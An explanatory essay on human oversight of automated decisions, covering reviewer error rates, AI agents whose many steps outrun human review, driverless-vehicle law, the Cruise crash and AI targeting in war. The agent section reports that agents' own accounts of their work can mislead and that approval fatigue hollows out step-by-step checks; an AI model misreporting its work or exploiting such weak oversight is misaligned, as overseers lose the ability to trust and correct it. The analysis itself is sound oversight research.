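In nearly all the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task beforehand. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or AI did better alone. The Swedish mammography trial similarly used software to decide which images needed a second reader. But the experiments that divided the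 work may have differed in other ways, so the analysis can't show that dividing it caused the improvement.

### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasized that a person keeps discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful".

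Green objects that, according to most research, people cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies make bad software look acceptable. Green argues that if officials trust a tool so little that someone must frequently override it, they should improve it or stop using it.

One example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin court let judges use COMPAS scores as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that can't change any is pointless. This is a little too simple, because a score could change the outcome of a close case without being the main reason for the sentence. But the court justified Loomis's sentence partly on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it anyway, so it's hard to see how the score helped in his case.

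Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who chose the software to the people who use it. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". After Williams's arrest, both the technology companies and Detroit's police chief blamed the investigators, who had been careless but hadn't chosen to buy the system. Green points out that the chief had said it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

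Green proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before adopting it. Some uses, including police face recognition, would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. If it wanted people and software to work together, it would have to test the combination, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. It could adopt the tool only if the officials made better decisions with it and could do the oversight the agency expected of them. The public or an elected body would also have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

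The benefits agency in the opening example could run such a test on 1,000 old claims whose correct outcomes it knew. It would discover the 18 extra errors before they affected anyone, and could then retrain its officials or change their task.

A test like this is harder for bail decisions because the correct outcome is often unknown. Officials who know they are being tested may also be more careful than usual, so the agency would need to keep testing after adoption. Public approval also depends on honest evidence, and Australia's Cabinet received a misleading proposal for Robodebt. These are reasons to design the tests well, but the policies in Green's survey required no test of the reviewers before adoption.

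### Hearings and appeals

The case for human review also rests on dignity and a fair hearing. Green cites research in which people judged algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and felt dehumanised when an algorithm evaluated them.

Green largely accepts this point and would leave decisions that need a lot of individual judgment mainly to people. The disagreement is about whether adding a human reviewer to the software achieves the same thing. An official who clicks through 1,000 files without speaking to anyone shows claimants little more respect than they would get from software alone, so the argument from dignity supports hearings much more than it supports routine approval.

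Appeals are also a better use of an imperfect reviewer, because people who received a wrong decision have more reason to appeal. Manheim and Homewood classify appeals as a way to correct failures rather than prevent them. Suppose 30 percent of appealed decisions are wrong. In 1,000 appeals, the official from the opening example, with the same error rates, would correct 120 of the 300 errors and create 28 new ones, reducing the total to 208. She may do better still, because appellants can bring evidence the software never had.

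But many people never appeal, and Green notes that a slow appeal lets the harm continue. An agency could partly compensate by having officials review a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

### Conditions that help reviewers

Several experiments found that people used AI better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its answer. Green describes this approach as promising. A reviewer who has already reached her own view can compare it with the software's answer. But she has to do the whole job first, which may use up the time the agency hoped to save.

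The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, AI help improved people's performance more when it included explanations. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. These results are compatible if explanations mainly persuade people to agree with the AI. Agreeing more often raises people's scores when the AI is usually right, but makes them worse at catching its errors. An agency that wants a safeguard should therefore test explanations on cases where the software is wrong.

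More time may help reviewers, though perhaps less than expected. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. AI improved their overall performance, but about 7 percent of the time wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

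Researchers know less about how much authority reviewers need. The Allegheny screeners declined to investigate about a third of the calls labelled mandatory, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. The approval rule didn't stop them from disagreeing, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many more false labels they would have rejected if they could have decided alone.

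Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, combine conditions like these in a framework for designing oversight. Reviewers need suitable skills and motivation, enough time, clear responsibilities, and software that shows its uncertainty. Like Baum and Laux, they also want other people to check many decisions for patterns, such as worse treatment of one group.

The framework's test of oversight is whether it reduces harm, and it describes three increasingly demanding ways to do so. In the first, a person takes over when the AI fails. In the second, the person detects the AI's errors. In the third, which the researchers call synergy, the person corrects the errors and leaves the AI's good decisions alone. The official in the opening example detects 40 percent of the errors, so she might appear to succeed at the second while making the agency's decisions worse overall. To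 notice this, the agency has to count the correct decisions its reviewers overturn as well as the errors they catch.

### AI agents that work faster than people can read

In all these experiments, the reviewer checked a single answer, such as a score or a label, whereas an AI agent may take many steps before it produces one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate these steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and that agents' own accounts of what they did can be misleading.

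Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a job and has a 1 percent chance of a serious error at each step, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A reviewer who checks every step and catches 40 percent of the errors reduces the chance of an uncaught error to about 45 percent. At 30 seconds a step, checking takes 50 minutes per job, even if she never wrongly stops the agent.

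In practice, a reviewer would probably stop reading closely. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving an agent's requests without paying attention. They also cite research on experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, or that its code was correct because it had passed some tests. Like Bainbridge, they worry that people's skills will fade.

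*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues from other people's research, and some of its evidence about agents comes from developers describing their own experience. It makes a strong case that approving every step is a poor safeguard, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of human supervision. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses at important moments, displays that help users catch up on the work, and rotating reviewers before they tire. An agency could, for example, let an agent read files freely but require approval before it deletes a record or stops a payment. If that left three approvals in a job instead of 100, the official would have time to open the file and check each one.

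## 2021 to 2026: vehicles with no driver

A driverless car makes far more decisions on a journey than anyone could approve one by one, so a law that permits such cars has to give the driver's duties to somebody else. Besides steering, a driver must obey police officers, stop after a crash and answer in court for breaking the rules. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a robotaxi run by Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn, but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026 a state law has let officers send the company a notice of noncompliance instead.

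### Germany's technical supervisor

A German law in force since July 2021 lets vehicles travel without a driver in approved areas, such as a shuttle bus route. It requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street, and the shuttle can pass only by crossing a solid white line. The shuttle stops, proposes the manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. If she approves, it drives around the van. But if the manoeuvre would endanger a cyclist, the software must not carry it out, even if she has approved it, and must instead put the vehicle in a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe with the hazard lights on. It must do the same if the vehicle loses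 its radio link to her.

Most oversight rules let a person override the software. Here the software can also override the supervisor, which makes sense because its sensors are in the street and she is elsewhere. She needs a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and the vehicle's keeper must insure her against liability. The insurance can compensate a victim, but she can still be prosecuted if she carelessly approves something dangerous.

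### The British act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives most of the driver's duties to companies. The government may authorise only vehicles that can travel "autonomously", safely and legally in specified places and conditions. A vehicle doesn't count as travelling autonomously if anyone is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Uber's test car in Tempe could not have qualified, because it needed Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road.

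Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to meet this test. The company must have a good reputation and enough money. If the vehicle commits even one traffic infraction, the government may suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement. On journeys where nobody inside the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems.

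Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey. The person in the driving seat is then the "user in charge", who can stop watching the road but must take over if the car issues a "transition demand". The car must give her enough time to prepare, drive safely in the meantime and cope if she doesn't respond. While the car is driving itself, she is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, such as speeding. The immunity ends when her time to take over runs out, and she must be fit to drive throughout. The UK Parliament put the burden of proof on the person who claims the immunity.

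| Driver's duty | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the vehicle fit to drive itself | Manufacturer and keeper | Authorised self-driving entity |
| Dealing with problems on a driverless journey | Technical supervisor, an individual | Licensed operator, usually a company |
| Compensating victims | Keeper's insurer | Vehicle's insurer, which can then claim from whoever was at fault |

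The case for immunity is that a person who may legally read a book while the car drives itself shouldn't go to prison for failing to watch the road. Without immunity, she could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The case against is that a death that might have sent a careless driver to prison could end with a fine for a company. The act partly addresses this by making it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

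Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver. Suppose human drivers have ten injury crashes over a certain distance, four of them because someone was drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Careful drivers would have six. An automated vehicle that has seven over the same distance is safer than the average driver but does not meet the standard.

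Much of the act still isn't in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) describes the position at the end of July. The government was consulting until 9 September on a draft statement of safety principles, and the act allows no vehicle to be authorised until both Houses of Parliament approve a final version. Nobody can benefit from the immunity before then, because it depends on the vehicle being authorised.

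Some other sections took effect in 2026. Since January, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Since May, companies have been able to apply for permits for driverless passenger services, and the government has invited them to join a pilot scheme. From 7 January 2027, sellers may not advertise a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has authorised it or listed it under an earlier law. That should reduce the confusion about what level 2 cars can do, which the NTSB noted after the Williston crash.

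### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her at about 19 miles an hour, and she ended up underneath it.

The Cruise car stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet at up to nearly eight miles an hour, dragging the woman along the road. Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a blow to the car's side. Its programmed response was to pull over to avoid blocking traffic. The woman survived with severe injuries, and the driver who had hit her first fled.

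An attentive human driver might also have hit her, since she landed in front of the car with almost no warning. But Exponent concluded that such a driver would have known something serious had happened and wouldn't have driven on without checking. The safety of a minimal risk condition depends on how well the software understands the situation. Here, the software treated moving out of traffic as the safest response to a minor crash, but it had misjudged what kind of crash it was in.

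Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. They met regulators that day and showed them a video of the crash, but didn't say that the car had dragged the woman. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, found that staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself", but that a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly in some meetings. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

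California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a penalty of $1.5 million. It then admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and it paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators more than a deliberate plan to deceive them. Whatever the motive, officials depended on the company for the most important fact when deciding whether the cars could stay on the road.

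### What remote assistants can do

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to help their cars. Waymo says its assistants don't steer or brake. When a car's software has low confidence about what to do, it sends them camera images and a question, such as whether a road is closed. The assistant can answer or suggest a route, and the software decides whether to follow the suggestion. Some other companies allow remote driving, in which a person controls the car directly, usually at low speed.

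Neither arrangement can prevent most sudden crashes. If a message takes 0.2 seconds each way and the assistant needs three seconds to understand the scene and reply, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 46 metres before the answer arrives. The drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took longer than those 3.4 seconds on average to resume driving, even when they had been watching the road. Assistance therefore works best for a car that has already stopped or can safely slow down.

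Remote assistance can also fail when many cars need help at once. If each of 1,000 cars sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the requests keep about eight assistants busy on average. If each car sends a request every three minutes, the company needs about 167 assistants. A similar surge happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. The surge in requests caused delays, and cars stood still in the road.

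A company can reduce such requests by letting its cars handle more situations alone, but it then loses a check on the software. It could keep that check by employing far more assistants than it normally needs, at considerable expense.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that writes international vehicle standards, adopted rules for automated driving systems. They cover everything from cars that ask a person to take over, like those under UN Regulation 157, to cars with no human driver. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) summarises the January draft of the rules, which requires the manufacturer to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

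The rules contain few numerical pass marks. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, they rely more on how the manufacturer manages safety, justifies its claims and monitors its cars than on strict tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft's main requirements.

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is a set of audited procedures for finding and reducing risks from development until the cars leave service. For example, an auditor of Uber's tests in Tempe should have questioned the decision to halve the number of operators.

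It must also submit a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For a car like Cruise's, part of it might look like this (the example is invented):

- The claim is that the car reaches a safe state after any collision.
- The argument is that it detects the collision and then pulls over, out of the way of traffic.
- The evidence is 10,000 simulated collisions.

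An assessor could ask whether any of those simulations had a person under the car. If none did, the evidence wouldn't support the word "any". But an assessor who didn't think to ask could accept the same safety case, whereas a fixed test that included a person under the car would catch the fault every time. A safety case can still cover conditions that a short list of tests would miss.

Manufacturers must support their claims with simulations and tests on tracks and real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed perfect sensors. A manufacturer relying on such a simulation would have to explain that limitation and show how the car performs when its sensors miss something.

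Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety problems and report those problems to the authorities. The cars must also record safety-related data in a standard format that others can retrieve, and protect it from tampering. With such records, regulators could have learned what Cruise's car did after the impact without relying on a video call. But the records help only if someone asks for them, and the manufacturer still writes the first report.

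The comparison with a human driver is inexact. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs treats the "competent and careful" driver as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it. For example, they may model how such a driver would react in a given situation, or use data on real drivers. The guidance does not presume that any method is better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore both claim to meet the standard after measuring their cars against different drivers. A single official benchmark would be easier to enforce, but might suit motorways in one country and not city streets in another.

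*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology. GlobalAutoRegs reports that regulators already plan further amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### Two agreements and one start date

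The forum adopted the rules in two legal forms because its members approve cars in different ways. The EU, Japan and many others belong to a 1958 agreement under which an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it is sold, and other members accept that approval. American manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards. The United States, Canada and China belong to a 1998 agreement, under which members develop technical rules and each country decides whether to put them into its own law. The rules are UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under the 1998 agreement.

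The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) explains that a qualified majority can adopt a regulation under the 1958 agreement, but a global technical regulation under the 1998 agreement needs consensus among the members voting. A similar requirement had blocked a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Consensus was probably easier to reach on vehicles because the 1998 agreement doesn't commit any country to putting the rules into its own law.

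Reports differ on when the rules take effect. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN News article republished by Global Issues, said in June that they would take effect in roughly one month. CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

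Members have six months from the official United Nations (2026) notice, dated 30 July, to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. The global technical regulation has no equivalent waiting period. The forum established it in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), but it has no legal effect on cars in a country until that country adopts it.

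NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that countries are expected to begin their own process for incorporating such a regulation, and to explain in writing if they decide they can't. Sidley predicts that the United States "almost certainly" won't copy it into American law. One obstacle is that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, while a safety case leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment.

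### Exemptions in the United States

American vehicle standards are written for cars with drivers. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. In 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in vehicles designed to operate without a driver. No federal standard yet sets how well an automated system must drive.

Until the standards change, a company can ask for an exemption. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA gave one to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. The law firm Hunton calls it the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, windscreen wipers, rear visibility and crash protection. Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Mondaq (2026).

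The exemption also lets NHTSA issue "operational authorizations", which can change or expand as the technology matures. These let NHTSA supervise how Zoox uses the software, even though it has no general standard for automated driving. This gives NHTSA more control than a simple exemption from the wiper rules would, but only over companies that need an exemption. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car may not need one if it keeps its steering wheel and pedals. Zoox must also get permission from states, and California requires several permits.

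NHTSA has begun work on a general standard by funding a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data. It also plans to update its guidance for the first time since 2017, with advice on remote assistance and safety management systems. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has asked Congress to make safety management systems mandatory, lift caps on deployment and prevent a patchwork of state laws. Companies would benefit from one set of rules, but if Congress overrode state law before a federal standard existed, it might leave no one with the power California used to stop Cruise.

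### Emergency scenes and school buses

On 8 July NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Vehicles had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency said these were not rare, unusual cases, but its letter did not name any company or set a standard. It asked developers to bring solutions to meetings and said it would continue to use its enforcement powers.

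A bill introduced by Representative Kevin Mullin would require companies to have an emergency hotline that responds within 30 seconds, and their cars to comply within two minutes when officials close an area to them. Two minutes is fast for a company moving a whole fleet, but an ambulance crew may not be able to wait that long, so the cars also need to recognise emergency vehicles by themselves.

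Waymo's cars have also had trouble with school buses. Drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 similar violations. Waymo changed its software and in December formally recalled about 3,000 cars, but the district reported more violations after the update. In January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

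A software recall can update every car in a fleet within days, whereas bad human drivers have to be retrained one at a time. But a software mistake also affects every car, and the update will fix it only if the engineers have correctly identified the cause.

### Comparing crash rates

Waymo has published the most detailed comparisons with human drivers. Its researchers, led by Kusano, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had on comparable roads.

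Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they help answer the objection that a robotaxi shouldn't be judged on crashes other people cause.

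Waymo had an interest in the results and took part in both studies, though the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the first and Swiss Re supplied the human data for the second. The human figures also need adjusting, because people don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones. The results cover one company's cars in a few, mostly sunny cities, and are weak evidence about Zoox's robotaxis or driving on a snowy motorway.

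The comparison is mainly with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, not with the careful and competent driver who sets the standard in British law. A reduction of 85 percent is large enough that Waymo's cars may well meet that standard for serious crashes. But a careful driver also stops for school buses and lets ambulances pass, and a car that fails to do so may never appear in the crash statistics.

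Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated in 2016 how far a fleet must travel without a death to show that it is safer than human drivers. Let *p* be the human death rate per mile and *N* the number of miles. If the fleet were only as safe as people, its chance of travelling *N* miles without a death would be about e^(−*pN*). For 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 percent, which gives

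*N* = −ln(0.05)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*

At the American rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *N* is about 275 million miles. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. The software should also stay much the same over those miles, but companies update it often, so the evidence may apply to a version no longer on the road.

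## 2022 to 2026: AI in targeting, and the talks on autonomous weapons

Robotaxi companies have to report their crashes, but armies publish very little about how often their software picks the wrong target. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, anonymous soldiers and court cases. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike by themselves have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed such weapons for more than a decade, and armies have meanwhile begun using AI to tell people what to attack.

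### From sensor data to a proposed target

Suppose that an army is looking for the people who fire rockets from a town. Its drones film the streets, its antennas pick up mobile phones, and its analysts keep files on known fighters. Targeting software can combine this information in several stages. (The example is invented.)

| Stage | What the software does | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
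| Detection | Finds a rocket launcher on a truck in the drone video | The launcher is a water tank |
| Tracking | Follows the truck to a house | It switches to a similar truck at a junction |
| Linking | Connects a phone in the truck to a man's name | He sold the phone last month |
| Scoring | Rates how closely he resembles known fighters | He drives a taxi and often carries them |
| Proposal | Lists the house with a weapon, a time and an estimate of civilian deaths | Another family has moved in |

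An officer then approves or rejects the proposal. If each of the five stages is right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right about 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵). An officer who sees just the house and the score can't tell which stage failed. She could spot the water tank by watching the video, but she would need another source to find out who owns the phone, much as the child welfare screeners in Allegheny County needed the families' real records to notice a faulty score.

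Analysts made similar mistakes when they drew up target lists by hand before AI, but software lets them produce far more targets. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That is about one target every 86 seconds. The reviews weren't necessarily rushed, since many officers can work at once and may have checked some targets beforehand, but careful review at that rate requires many reviewers.

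Rules on autonomous weapons may not apply to any of this software. If software proposes a house as a target, an officer approves it and a pilot bombs it, an operator has selected the target. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the bomb is then at most semi-autonomous and needs no senior review for autonomy, and the software isn't a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the directive applies to AI that recommends courses of action to commanders.

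The laws of war still apply to the officer's decision, and she must do what is feasible to verify that the target is military. But those laws don't specify how long she should take, what the screen should show her or how many errors the software may make. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that decision support can weaken the judgment these laws depend on, because of automation bias and because users can't see how the software reached its answer.

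An army can also move a weapon from one category to another by changing its orders. Just Security's example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. Used that way, the drone is semi-autonomous, but it could become autonomous without any new hardware.

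### The allegations about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation into Lavender, a system the Israeli army allegedly used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

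The officers said that staff had manually checked a sample of several hundred of these suspects and found the software right about 90 percent of the time. The army then approved it for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The army often bombed suspects at home, and in the first weeks of the war it allegedly accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

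The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

This disagreement is partly about words, because a database that rates people can serve as a target list if officers treat it as one. The main dispute is over whether analysts carried out the independent examination that the rules required. Logs of what each officer opened, and for how long, would do much to settle it, but the army has not published any.

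If the officers were right, the human check could have corrected almost none of the errors. Confirming that the target is a man catches an error only when the target is a woman, so a male taxi driver mistaken for a fighter would pass. An error rate of 10 percent among 37,000 suspects would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

A slower review was possible. Reviewing 37,000 suspects at 20 seconds each would take one person about 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take about 770 shifts, which 26 people could finish in a month. Ten minutes may still be too short to establish who someone is, but it would give an officer time to open the file.

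### Two political commitments

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States had proposed standards that cover such software. The final version, published that November, is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. It applies to decision support as well as weapons. Under it, governments should test systems thoroughly, train users to resist automation bias and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. It is not legally binding, and nobody checks whether governments comply.

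An early draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left that out. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their one-sentence statement covered only that decision. An AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles could still mislead the people making it.

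### The April targeting doctrine

On 9 January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. In April the US military approved a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets. The Pentagon did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and described it in June, in an article republished by NDTV.

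The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. A new chapter on the future predicts systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the person from in the loop to on the loop, able to stop the system only in the time it allows. The doctrine adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

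The quoted passages don't specify which actions AI might initiate, and having a drone take a second look at a truck is very different from bombing the house where the truck stopped. The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI and says its use requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't provide them.

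Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The official's account and the chapter can both be true, since the official described the present and the chapter describes the future. The official's account is also compatible with heavy use of AI in targeting. An AI system that proposes 1,000 targets doesn't autonomously select any of them if an officer approves each one, even if each approval takes only 20 seconds.

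AI could also make targeting more careful. The new edition includes more on reducing civilian harm. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a primary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg did not attribute that strike to AI. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. A false alarm would take up that person's time but would not kill anyone. An army could use software this way without letting AI initiate anything.

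### Rewriting Directive 3000.09

On 5 June President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. IANS reported that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, so the public could not tell whether the update would keep the review by three senior officials or change the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

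Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that the rush would weaken testing. In a letter to Hegseth, he quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by AI targeting recommendations (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). His question is reasonable, because Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

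Just Security called for the update to specify how closely an operator must define a target group. Suppose, for example, that a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are attacking the group the commander chose or choosing targets themselves. The answer affects which category the swarm belongs to and who is responsible if it hits a farmer's tractor.

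The Senate Armed Services Committee approved much more detailed rules on 10 June, in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, people would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to give them adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records could resolve disputes like the one over Lavender, at least for investigators with access to them.

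A statute would also be harder to change than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. But the same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and relies on a testing office to check these weapons even though the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would survive.

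The Senate draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not include that ban. The draft therefore leaves AI advice largely unrestricted, even on the use of nuclear weapons.

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. Creating the command requires a law, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain large numbers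 of cheap uncrewed systems. Many of these may have remote pilots, so it's unclear from the command's name how many will choose their own targets.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks, but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

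A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments normally decide how their armed forces fight within the law, and that commanders need to know their tools will work when needed. Anthropic could answer that a manufacturer knows its product's faults and has no duty to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could buy from someone else.

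In February 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March, calling the designation illegal retaliation, and later that month Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both the designation and Trump's order.

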